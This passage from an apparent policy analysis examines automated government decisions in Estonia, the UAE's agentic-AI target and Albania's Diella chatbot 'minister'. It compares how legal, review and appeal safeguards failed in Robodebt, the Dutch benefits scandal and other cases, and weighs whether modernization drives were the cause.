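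The committee spent more of its discussion on the electronic stamp. The ministry had dropped a requirement to stamp every automated decision because existing law already regulated stamps. The Supreme Court's administrative chamber wanted the requirement restored. Ando Kiviberg, the committee's chair, explained that a stamp applied when the system creates a file may not show when the agency took the decision. This could cause confusion if the law had changed in between.

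Pärnamägi replied that a decision must state its date anyway, and that falsifying the date would be a crime. Erik Janson, who also answered the committee's technical questions, added that protecting a decision against later changes depends on the security of the whole database. Nobody had studied in detail what automatic stamping would cost or how much extra work it would create for the state's systems.

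The committee voted six to one to restore the stamp, except on decisions that an agency may communicate informally. Pärnamägi had explained that notification rules are looser for decisions in a person's favour. A felling permit favours the landowner, so the exception might well cover decisions like those in Päraküla. Such decisions could be the ones for which outsiders most need a reliable record of what the agency approved and when.

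These arguments matter because people need reliable records to challenge automated decisions. If a decision exists only as a database entry, the person affected needs to be able to prove what the entry contained on a given day.

### Was parliament in a hurry?

Parliament adopted the bill six weeks after its first reading, and the final sitting dealt with 28 acts. The Tartu law faculty sent its comments late and complained that the deadline had fallen at the end of the year, during exams. These are signs of haste, but the government had brought a similar bill to an earlier parliament, so lawyers had had years to think about the subject. The committee also changed the text in response to the Supreme Court.

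The haste is easier to see in the rest of the government's programme. It proposed requiring officials, from May 2026, to consider AI whenever they prepare a law. This could do some good, because the best time to ask whether a rule suits a computer is before parliament adopts it, when the drafters can still add a hardship clause or decide that a person must handle certain cases. But if officials must fill in a form that lists possible uses of AI and has no space for reasons against it, most drafts will probably contain some uses. The duty would be more balanced if officials also had to identify the decisions that should stay with a person.

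On the day it adopted bill 866 SE, the Riigikogu also approved a supplementary budget with €10.98 million for Eesti.ai, the national AI programme, which is supposed to improve people's AI skills and make the public sector more efficient. That is less than 0.1 percent of the €19.5 billion in spending planned for 2026. Unlike Robodebt, Eesti.ai costs the budget money, so it puts much less pressure on any agency to find a certain number of debts. Parliament did not always put new technology first. In the same budget, it took €600,000 from the social ministry's IT investments to raise an allowance for single parents.

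Another act creates Sätla, a shared database for drafting laws. The government expects it to save officials 1,855 working days of technical work a year, equivalent to roughly eight full-time jobs, and to make further automation easier. This target carries little risk, because if Sätla misses it, officials will spend longer formatting drafts, but nobody will be billed for a debt they don't owe.

A law on speeding up the courts is more worrying. It raises the fees for bringing a case to the administrative courts, which hear challenges to official decisions, including automated ones, by an average of 200 percent. The government wants to cover more of the courts' costs and discourage hopeless claims. People with little money can still apply for help, and asylum seekers pay nothing. Judges will also be able to decide clear-cut administrative cases without a hearing.

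On the same day, Parliament therefore made it easier to automate decisions and more expensive to challenge them. There is no sign that anyone planned the two laws together, and there are reasonable arguments for each. But together they weaken the assumption that people will correct the computer's mistakes by going to court. Someone who receives a wrong demand for €50 is unlikely to pay a substantial fee to contest it, so a small error can persist across thousands of notices.

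### Safeguards that worked late

In Estonia, some safeguards were bypassed and others worked. The Environmental Board automated felling permits without making sure that an official would see the unusual ones, and parliament wrote general limits only after several agencies had been making automated decisions for years, when the limits should have come first. But the Supreme Court addressed the substance of the problem in Päraküla, and its judges then helped improve the new law. In Australia, by contrast, the government avoided a binding court ruling on Robodebt for years.

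Estonia was also lucky in which systems it automated first. Land tax and undisputed debts leave little room for a disaster on the scale of Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal. Estonia has not tried a harsh anti-fraud programme backed by a savings target, so its safeguards are untested against one. The evidence that a modernization agenda led to the automated felling permits is also weak. A busy agency might register routine notices by computer even without a national ambition to lead in digital government.

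One of Estonia's best-known safeguards is the data tracker, an online service that lets people see which authorities have looked at their personal data. Few countries offer anything comparable. The tracker is a good idea because an official who knows that people can see every search of their data has a reason not to look up a neighbour out of curiosity.

The tracker is much less useful when the agency itself acts without proper legal authority. An Estonian agency once read people's bank statements without an adequate legal basis. Someone reading a complete log could see that an agency had looked at their account, but not whether the law allowed it. Most people would reasonably assume that it did. To find out, they would have to check the log, suspect a problem, and get a lawyer or regulator to examine the statute. A legal review before the agency gained access would have protected everyone,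 including people who never check the log.

The police may face the same question with cameras that read vehicle number plates. In 2025, while the public was debating whether the existing cameras were lawful, the head of the Police and Border Guard Board described a larger aim of connecting the whole network of public cameras to AI that would detect offences automatically. As of March 2026, the police had not published an exact plan.

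## The United Arab Emirates' target for AI agents and Albania's AI minister

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania both announced that AI would take over government work before explaining which decisions it would make. The UAE plans to use AI agents across half of its federal government within two years. Albania gave a chatbot the title of minister and promised that it would rid public contracts of corruption. Both governments openly wanted to be the first in the world. By early December 2026, it was still hard to identify any decision that either government had handed over to AI.

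### A deadline before a strategy

On 23 April 2026 the UAE cabinet announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He expected the UAE's government to be the first to use them on this scale. The government also hoped to cut costs, raise productivity and speed up services.

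Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the project, and the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, chairs the task force that runs it. For the next two years, the government will assess ministers and agency heads partly on how fast they adopt the new model. In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, Sheikh Mohammed listed the criteria as "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI".

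The UAE did most of its planning after setting the target. On 12 May, Al Gergawi's team was still working out what it needed to reach 50 percent, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, seven months into the two-year period. China's top court also set a deadline for AI in its courts before it had its own language model.

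In the UAE, the target preceded the choice of systems, as we would expect if a modernization agenda were driving delegation. In Australia, by contrast, officials had thought of automating welfare checks before anyone estimated the savings. But the order of events can help explain a transfer of authority only if one has taken place, and the public record in the UAE so far consists mostly of preparations.

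### From the first list of services to FedAI

Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that in May the cabinet approved a first list of services, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement does not name the individual services, and the categories give little idea of the risks because they cover almost everyone who deals with the government. A service for residents could be a change of address or a decision on whether someone may stay in the country.

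Each ministry and federal agency had to form a team, led by its minister or head, to convert at least half of its work to AI agents. The teams also set their own targets and choose their own progress indicators, so the people whom the government will judge on speed help decide what counts as progress.

The cabinet also started a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, with separate courses for leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and future trainers. Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, reports that nine technology companies have joined the programme. Training could be a safeguard if it teaches staff to recognize wrong outputs and gives them the confidence to reject them. Companies that sell AI have less reason to teach officials when not to use it, so the universities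 that helped develop the programme could teach that part.

In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents for strategy, policy and performance management, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). An agent that drafts a strategy has much less direct power over people than one that decides on permits, but both could count towards the target.

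The November strategy came with FedAI, a shared platform that gives agencies access to AI models and lets them reuse each other's systems. The title of The National's article, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), reflects the government's emphasis on speed. Two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners that would join FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists several of the strategy's targets. Government operations should take at least 50 percent less time, at least 90 percent of the agents should run on secure government infrastructure, and the quality and accuracy of the government's output should improve by 90 percent.

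The accuracy target makes more sense as a 90 percent cut in errors than as a 90 percent increase in accuracy. An office that decides 95 of 100 cases correctly cannot become 90 percent more accurate, because that would mean about 180 correct decisions out of 100. It could cut its errors by 90 percent, from 5 in 100 to 0.5, but the government can only show it has achieved this if it knows how many errors its officials make now.

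The cabinet has also approved Mira, an AI assistant due in March 2027. Sky News Arabia reports that it will be the unified and exclusive platform for the federal government's services. This could spare people from searching through dozens of websites. But if Mira is the only way to apply, someone whose case it cannot handle will need a way to reach an official.

Dubai, one of the country's seven emirates, has a separate programme. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reported in October that the programme would assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies. These uses should not count towards the federal target of 50 percent.

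### What half of a government means

The April and May announcements do not define what the 50 percent is a share of. They refer variously to sectors, services and operations, and other official statements refer to processes or tasks, all of which would be counted very differently.

Suppose a ministry offers ten services and handles a million cases a year, and its five least-used services account for 20,000 of those cases. Moving those five to AI agents would cover 50 percent of its services but only 2 percent of its cases. If its busiest service, say the renewal of a routine certificate, accounts for 500,000 cases, moving that service alone would cover 10 percent of its services and half of its cases. Either way, the ministry could claim to have reached 50 percent without letting an agent deny anyone something important.

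The announcements also leave open how much an agent must do for a service to count. The agent might only collect documents, or it might recommend a decision for an official to approve, or issue the decision itself. Sheikh Mohammed's phrase "autonomous execution and decision-making" suggests that agents would issue decisions, although the slogan at the August workshop, "Human leads, AI enables", suggests a smaller role.

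In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, calls 50 percent achievable if it means services that use AI in some way, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks a lack of trust and unresolved questions of accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. This seems right, so the government could meet its target while delegating very little authority to AI.

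### The safeguards announced so far

The government has announced some sensible precautions. It will introduce agents in phases and assess their performance and impact during the rollout. On the day it set the target, the cabinet approved a guide for digital projects that recommends feasibility studies and pilots. In May it ordered officials to draft a federal law on AI in health care, which is to cover safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights. If the law follows that outline, patients will have clearer protection than people who apply for a licence or a permit.

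The April and May announcements do not identify any decisions reserved for human officials or explain how to appeal an agent's decision. The November strategy may address these points, but the targets reported from it do not. Hosting agents on secure government infrastructure protects people's data but does not make the agents' decisions more accurate. People can presumably still use existing complaint procedures and courts, but they may not know that an agent handled their case.

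The cabinet also adopted a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between agencies, so that people don't have to submit the same document repeatedly. However, a mistake in one record can then affect decisions at several agencies, so people need a way to see and correct the record itself.

Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that the UAE already has most of the computing capacity it needs, which few governments could claim. He expects redesigning procedures to be the hardest part and to take several years. He also recommends deciding in advance which decisions agents may make alone, which an official must review and which should stay with people. Because the population is so multilingual, he wants the government to keep checking for bias after a system goes live. Ranjan broadly supports the project, and the government could adopt his suggestions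 without giving up its deadline.

### How a public deadline changes an official's choice

An official who has to approve a new system weighs the risk of approving it too early against the cost of waiting. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault that would do 100 units of harm, and three more months of testing would find it. The delay would cost the public 5 units in slower service. More testing is worthwhile, because the expected harm is twice the cost of the delay:

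0.10 × 100 = 10

The official may see it differently. Superiors will notice a missed deadline immediately, but a fault may not come to light for years, and by then the official may have moved on. If the official expects to bear the whole cost of the delay, but sees only one chance in five of taking the blame for a fault, the fault counts for just 2 units:

0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2

This is less than 5, so the official approves the system at once. The deadline has made delay worse for the official personally without making faults any easier to trace. It has not made the official careless about harm in general.

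The UAE's criteria partly correct for this by including quality of implementation, though quality is harder to measure than the number of services converted. An official who thinks a service is unsuitable for an agent also has to say so to a minister or agency head whose own assessment depends on converting services.

Deadlines can also have good effects. Agencies often keep pointless procedures for years because nobody has a reason to review them, and a deadline can provide one. An agency in a hurry will probably start with its easiest services, as a cautious agency would. It might even relabel existing software as an agent, which would make the statistics misleading but leave the public no worse off. The incentive to cut corners would be strongest in early 2028, near the deadline, if an agency had run out of easy services before reaching 50 percent.

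### What evidence would settle the question in the UAE

The most useful test would be to have trained officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and then compare the two sets of decisions. An agency should also measure its officials' error rate before it introduces the agent, since people make mistakes too. The phased introduction also allows a comparison between services that already use agents and similar ones that don't yet. But if the easiest services go first, the agents will look better than they are.

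The government could also publish how many decisions agents make alone, how many cases they pass to officials, and how many decisions officials later reverse. If waiting times fell and the error rate did not rise, the project would be a success, and people who now wait weeks for a permit would benefit. A rise in wrongful refusals would be evidence of harm. The number of complaints is weaker evidence, because it can be low when mistakes are rare or when people don't know how to complain.

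Another encouraging sign would be an agency delaying or withdrawing a system after a disappointing pilot and explaining why, because that would show that the checks could stop a project despite the deadline.

### How a chatbot became a minister

Albania's Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). It is therefore a language-model system, and its avatar wears traditional Albanian dress.

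In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and take charge of public tenders. The Standard's *Diella* (2025) reports that he promised this would end corruption in government contracts, a major obstacle to Albania's accession to the European Union. Albania had opened full membership negotiations a year earlier and hopes to join by 2030. *Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?* (Ceva, 2026) notes that the government's profile calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and cites a Reuters report that Rama wanted tenders to be "100% free of" corruption.

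The government also aimed the appointment at a foreign audience. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), the prime minister presented Diella to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 as a world first. The Tirana Times criticized Diella as an avatar "sold abroad as proof of modernization" while the country's governance problems continued. Albania's government has promoted Diella itself, whereas Estonia's justice ministry eventually denied the story of its robot judge.

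President Bajram Begaj was careful about the appointment. Analysts quoted by Courthouse News understood his decree of 12 September 2025 to give Rama responsibility for Diella's "creation and functioning". When asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj avoided calling the role a ministerial post.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the clauses about Diella in two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or any law. On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected their case by a majority.

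The court's announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), explains that the court could not review the clauses on any of three possible grounds:

- It can review general rules, but these clauses affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute.
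- It can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one, whatever the decrees call it.

In its full reasoning, published on 9 November, the court was blunter, describing Diella as a program for processing public procurement data that has no legal capacity and is neither a minister nor a ministry (Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

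The government won largely because the court found that Diella was not a minister. The court also said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, which limits what Rama can do with Diella. An official who awards a contract on Diella's advice therefore remains responsible for it. The ruling seems to leave open whether parliament could pass a law allowing software to decide some tenders.

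Because Diella holds no office, the rules on a minister's eligibility and conflicts of interest do not apply to it. Those rules would mean little for software anyway, but the people who choose Diella's criteria and maintain it can have conflicts of interest. According to a Swiss newspaper article by Anliker, AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister.

### What Diella does in practice

Diella's established job is to help people use the online portal, but its role in tenders is much less clear. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that Rama expected Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but that the government had not fully explained how. The court's description suggests that it plays a supporting role, processing data. Neither account identifies a contract that Diella has awarded.

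According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, the parliamentary leader of the opposition Democratic Party, Gazment Bardhi, dismissed Diella as propaganda. His party also warned against delegating public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices. These complaints do not fit together very well, because if Diella is only propaganda, the government has delegated nothing to it. On the available evidence, the first complaint is closer to the truth for now, but the second would matter a great deal if Diella started to score bids.

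The actor Anila Bisha, who provided Diella's face and voice, has also sued the government. She says she agreed to their use only on the e-Albania portal. The government denies misusing her likeness.

### The investigation of the agency behind it

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the director of AKSHI and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged both with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization, and have also charged two technology company owners. In August IntelliNews, summarizing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had been indicted by then, and the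 investigation was continuing.

The suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development, and the charges are not evidence that the software is biased. Rama has defended AKSHI, arguing that its online services ended the queues at government offices and saved people money, which could be true even if the alleged crimes took place.

Still, the case shows why software alone would struggle to prevent corruption in tenders. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A program that compares bids could not have protected him. It also can't do much if an official writes the requirements so that only one company can meet them, because that company's bid will deserve the highest score. Software could be more useful for finding suspicious patterns, such as rival bids with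 identical wording or a company that keeps winning without competition.

The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. That would reassure a losing bidder only if someone outside AKSHI could see the scoring criteria, every change to them, and the name of the official who approved the result. Otherwise the bidder could not tell whether a low score came from the published rules or from altered ones.

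No statistic can prove that tenders are free of corruption, since successful corruption stays hidden. But more bidders per tender, fewer tenders with only one bidder and prices closer to those in comparable countries would be good signs. Fewer appeals would be harder to interpret, given the threats that prosecutors are investigating. Before anyone could connect an improvement with Diella, the government would have to publish which tenders Diella had worked on and what it did in each.

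## Which safeguards failed, and whether modernization was the cause

Neither the UAE nor Albania has identified a decision that AI now makes, so nobody can yet judge how their safeguards work in practice. The table compares the other six cases. "Absent" means that nobody required or carried out the check, and "bypassed" means that officials avoided it or disregarded its result. "Ineffective" means that the check took place but left most of the harm uncorrected. "Effective" means that it corrected a fault for more than one person, however late. "Unclear" means that there is too little public evidence to tell, and does not imply that the check worked.

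| Safeguard | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Michigan | Telangana | China's courts | Estonian felling permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Bypassed: law required fortnightly income | Ineffective: courts accepted the harsh reading | Bypassed: federal rules required an employee to decide | Unclear | Absent: no law on AI in court | Absent: no explicit authorization |
| Legal advice | Bypassed: officials set 2014 warnings aside | Bypassed: superiors ignored 2017 memo | Bypassed: agency ignored ex-director's objection | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
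| Assessment and pilot | Bypassed: pilot began after approval | Absent: no human rights assessment | Unclear | Unclear: no published test results | Unclear: results mostly cover speed | Unclear |
| Human review | Bypassed: officers stopped investigating | Ineffective: reviewers never saw why a case scored highly | Mostly bypassed: computer alone made 64% of unappealed findings | Ineffective: disagreeing took extra work | Unclear: warnings may deter judges | Absent: no official saw the notices |
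| Reasons | Absent: letters did not explain the calculation | Ineffective: parents' questions often went unanswered | Ineffective: form did not mention fraud | Absent: no notice | Absent: defence often unaware of predictions | Unclear |
| Appeal | Ineffective until 2019 test cases | Ineffective until 2019 ruling | Ineffective: most people did not appeal | Partly effective: court ordered new checks | Ineffective: defendants cannot dispute hidden predictions | Effective, late: Supreme Court ruling |
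| Ombudsman or auditor | Bypassed: officials misled the Ombudsman | Ineffective: government did not act on warnings | Ineffective: federal finding came after automated findings stopped | Unclear: state withheld the code | Absent: top court assesses its own programme | Absent: no duty to audit |
| Legislature | Bypassed: no bill | Effective, late: 2020 inquiry | Effective, late: ban on computer-only findings | Unclear | Unclear | Effective, late: 2026 law |

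No check before launch clearly worked in any of these cases. The effective checks came from courts and legislatures, usually years later. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) describes an "almost total breakdown" of the checks that tribunals, ombudsmen and similar bodies should have provided against Robodebt. Carney had himself ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member. But the pattern partly reflects how the cases became known, because a bad system that a lawyer stops at the draft stage harms nobody and rarely gets into the newspapers.

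### How officials get past a check

Leaving one fact out of a decision paper can disable several checks at once. Australian ministers relied on a checklist stating whether each proposal needed legislation, and on a brief from the Department of Finance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that ministers lacked the time and, in most cases, the ability to re-examine such points themselves. Once Human Services had removed the mention of averaging from the proposal, ministers had little reason to ask about the law. Even so, anyone who compared the number of people to be checked with the number officers could review by hand could have asked who would do the work.

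Officials can also present a new system as a continuation of an old one. Human Services, for example, said it had always averaged incomes, although it had previously done so only in a few cases, after an investigation.

Keeping old software unchanged can itself be a problem when the law changes. Carney describes this in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a rule-based system that gives jobseekers demerit points and suspends payments when it records that they have missed a requirement. New legislation had replaced a mandatory penalty with a discretionary one, which required an inquiry into the person's circumstances, but nobody programmed the change into the system. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the department was administering the system contrary to law.

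In other cases, governments built the system first and found a legal basis later. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on poverty, identified this as a common fault of digital welfare programmes. He drew on about 60 submissions from governments, researchers and campaigners. His examples included SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Aadhaar began in 2009 without a legal framework and covered more than 1.2 billion people by the time of the report. India's Supreme Court upheld it in 2018, with some caveats, and Alston thought the judges seemed to regard such technology as inevitable. It must be harder for a court to reject a system that most of the country already depends on.

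Alston also objects that, without a bill, parliament holds no debate and the public cannot influence the design before the government has paid for it. Estonia's 2026 law on automated decisions has the same weakness, although the debate over it was better than most.

Moving the burden of proof to the citizen has much the same effect as removing the investigator, because the agency no longer has to prove anything. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes how the website made this worse. The letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt or which period it covered, and they gave no telephone number. They directed people to a long legal text with a "Next" button at the bottom. By clicking it, people admitted the overpayment and agreed to a repayment plan. Many clicked to find out how to object.

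An agency may also keep a human reviewer but withhold the information or time the reviewer needs. Dutch officials did not know why the risk model had selected a parent. Officials in Telangana had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the software. This method is probably the easiest to defend in public, since the agency can truthfully say that a person looks at every case.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) classifies other ways institutions protect a system once people start to challenge it, including denying responsibility, downplaying harm, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making concessions to gain time. Tudge's changes to the Robodebt website fit the last of these, whatever he intended. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025) examines how senior Australian officials avoided acknowledging or recording that the scheme was harmful. They cast doubt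 on legal advice, created misleading accounts inside their agencies, and sidelined staff who raised concerns. Leaving a legal opinion in draft for 15 months, for example, lets an organization pretend not to know what the opinion says.

### Where the records support the causal claim

Robodebt is the only case in which documents connect a savings figure and a deadline to the loss of particular checks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission listed a "rushed and unrealistic timetable" among the main factors behind Mark Withnell's deception, along with Malisa Golightly's pressure on staff to meet the time limits and early cost predictions. The commission also thought that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented the scheme from being approved without new legislation, if it had gone ahead at all. Withnell and Golightly knew of a lawful version that cost more. This is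 good evidence that the department would have automated less, or later, without the promised savings.

The same list includes the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. Either could have happened without a modernization agenda. But Withnell had received the other department's warning by January 2015, so ignorance cannot fully explain what he did next.

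The proposals went through cabinet "with remarkable speed", according to the Royal Commission's overview (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2023). The whole package was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the measure that became Robodebt. Moynihan argues that senior officials came to treat the expected savings as targets, and that the government judged the scheme by gross savings instead of accuracy. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell stayed silent knowing that the savings depended on averaging. The later investigation cleared her of corrupt conduct. The emails between Golightly and Withnell are a safer basis for the causal argument than Campbell's motives.

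In the Netherlands, officials dropped a check because of a backlog, using a debt threshold in place of proof of intent, but that shortcut needed no new technology. No known document shows that an official refused to clear a parent because fraud detection had to pay for itself.

Michigan's case is the most similar to Robodebt because the agency turned down a version of the system with an examiner, but the records don't show why. An email with complaints about the cost of examiners would make a strong case that modernization was the cause, while one showing that managers simply trusted the logic trees would weaken it.

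The link to modernization is weaker still in Telangana, where the cancellations began before the software arrived, and in Estonia, where an ordinary wish to register notices quickly would explain the felling permits. China's deadlines very likely sped up the purchase of court software. Whether they also moved authority from judges to the software depends on how often judges depart from it, and there are no good figures on that.

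A wish to lead the world in technology is the motive with the least evidence. *Technology and public law* lists the "desire to be at the forefront of technology" among the reasons governments automate, along with savings and efficiency. That is plausible, and the UAE and Albania have openly expressed such a desire, but no public record from any of the eight cases shows an official dropping a check in order to be first.

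### Rival explanations

Many people who have studied these scandals think technology was secondary. *A failure of artificial intelligence* (Graycar and Masters, 2021) calls Robodebt a malign process that was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatize people on benefits. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Moynihan recalls that Morrison wanted to be a "strong welfare cop" and that Tudge warned on television that people might end up in prison. The Royal Commissioner, in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), urged politicians to abandon the "narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient". OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* makes a similar argument about the Netherlands, where it finds the root causes in a rightward political shift and in assumptions about foreigners.

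Hostility explains some things that modernization cannot, such as why a Dutch parent could lose the whole benefit over a missing signature. It also helps explain who got the worst systems. Alston observes that governments impose conditions on welfare recipients that people would never accept in programmes for the better-off, and that officials often overstate fraud.

But automated welfare can break the law even when the policy behind it is not very hostile to claimants. The Targeted Compliance Framework followed an expert review that found most penalties on jobseekers unwarranted. Its aim, which Carney considers sensible, was to reserve the harshest penalties for persistent or serious breaches. Yet the system counted a 28-day period from the wrong event, which put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments too early. In one quarter, it suspended payments to about 30 percent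 of the jobseekers subject to its requirements. Carney blames the government for spending too little on the complex software the policy required.

Austerity is a stronger rival explanation because it can explain the savings target itself. Alston found that digital welfare reforms had often come with deep cuts, narrower eligibility and tougher sanctions. He warned against a digital welfare state serving as a "Trojan Horse" for hostility to welfare and regulation. On this view, governments that want to spend less now use computers to do it, but would find another way without them.

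The Robodebt figures suggest that the computer mattered more than that. The savings estimate came to about A$1,400 a person. At that rate, 30,000 manual reviews a year would have saved A$168 million over four years:

30,000 × 4 × 1,400 = 168,000,000

That is about a seventh of the A$1.2 billion in the proposal. The officers chose the riskiest cases, so they would probably have recovered more from each. The department could also have hired more officers, but their cost would have reduced the saving. Austerity gave the government a reason to look for A$1.2 billion, and automation without investigations made the figure look achievable.

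A harsh statute is probably the best explanation for the size of the Dutch debts, since a proportionate rule would have kept most of them small with or without a risk model. That explanation does not fit Robodebt, where the statute protected claimants but officials ignored it. A harsh law also makes automation riskier, because software applies it to everyone who meets its conditions, including people a sympathetic official might have spared.

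Fear of ministers explains why officials who had doubts kept quiet. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* describes the harm done when officials pay too much attention to ministers and too little to the public interest. The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024) reports that a public service investigation found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 current and former officials and blamed their "dogged pursuit to deliver on a government priority". The Australian Public Service Commission considers persistence admirable in public servants if they are equally committed to evidence and critical thinking.

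Officials did not need an order to be afraid. Golightly told a colleague that Morrison wanted to avoid legislation, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Morrison had never said so. An official who guesses what a minister wants can therefore remove a safeguard that the minister might have kept. Fear and modernization overlap as explanations, because a public savings figure or deadline makes it easier to guess what a minister wants. However, Withnell seems to have feared Golightly, a fellow official, more than any minister.

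Finally, these may have been ordinary failed projects. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), in a submission on Robodebt, blamed "poorly designed and implemented automation" and denied that the scheme showed the dangers of automation itself. Government projects can go wrong without anyone planning harm. From 2004 to 2020, Australia's welfare agency misallocated earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit periods, a mistake that Carney describes as unintentional and undetected. It produced small underpayments as well as overpayments, so it is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to harm claimants. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

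That seems right for the apportionment mistake and Estonia's missing green networks, but less convincing for Robodebt after January 2015. The software broadly did what its designers intended, and several of them knew that another department considered it unlawful.

These explanations are more compatible than they appear. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analyse the Dutch scandal as safety engineers might analyse an accident, looking at the whole system instead of one faulty part. They argue that algorithmic decision-making helped create the harm and also amplified it. "Amplified" is about right for the Dutch risk model but too weak for Robodebt, where removing the investigations created false debts.

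### The cost of waiting

People also suffer when governments automate too slowly. A creditor who waits two years for a judgment may go out of business, and a family may fall behind on rent while its benefit application sits in a queue. Alston, despite his criticism, thought digital technology could make an "immense positive difference" to poorer people. Moynihan gives the example of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, where automatic renewals save people from losing coverage over paperwork. *The use of algorithmic systems by public administrations* notes the hope that algorithms will apply the law more efficiently and protect rights better, but adds that the benefits do not always appear and are rarely evenly distributed.

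Suppose 8,000 people are waiting for a benefit of €1,000 a month to which they are entitled. A new system is ready, but testing it would take three more months, delaying €24 million in payments. Without the tests, the system would wrongly refuse 2 percent of them, or 160 people, who would each need a year to get the decision reversed, delaying €1.92 million. Measured by delayed money alone, launching at once is clearly better.

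The total doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls, since each of the 160 people would go without €12,000. But the agency can avoid most of the dilemma by letting the system approve clear applications at once and sending every possible refusal to an official. Some payments would be wrong, so this works only if the agency recovers them gently, unlike the Dutch authority, which paid quickly and then recovered the money harshly.

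The argument for speed is much weaker for debt collection. People gained nothing from getting a Robodebt letter sooner, and some of the supposed debts dated from 2010–11, so another year of testing would have delayed only the government's revenue.

Faster decisions also do not make up for the loss of other rights. *The high score nobody wants* examines algorithms used in welfare sanctioning in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, and concludes that their efficiency does not mitigate the disadvantages of their opacity. A claimant who is refused without explanation still has little idea what to dispute, even if the decision comes sooner.

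### Quiet successes and hidden failures

Researchers study scandals because scandals leave records. If an agency rushes a system into use and it works, nobody orders an inquiry. This can make haste look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a government runs 100 hurried projects and 100 careful ones, and 10 of the hurried projects and 2 of the careful ones end in scandal. Ten of the 12 scandals would involve haste, even though 90 percent of the hurried projects caused none. Hurried projects would be five times as likely to end in scandal, but nobody could calculate that from the scandals alone.

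Robodebt shows why the comparison matters. It was one of many proposals in the same budget round, and Withnell's division had handled 11 or 12 earlier budget measures in his time. If nearly every proposal is rushed, nearly every failed proposal will have been rushed too. The emails are useful because they show what officials gave up, as well as that they were in a hurry.

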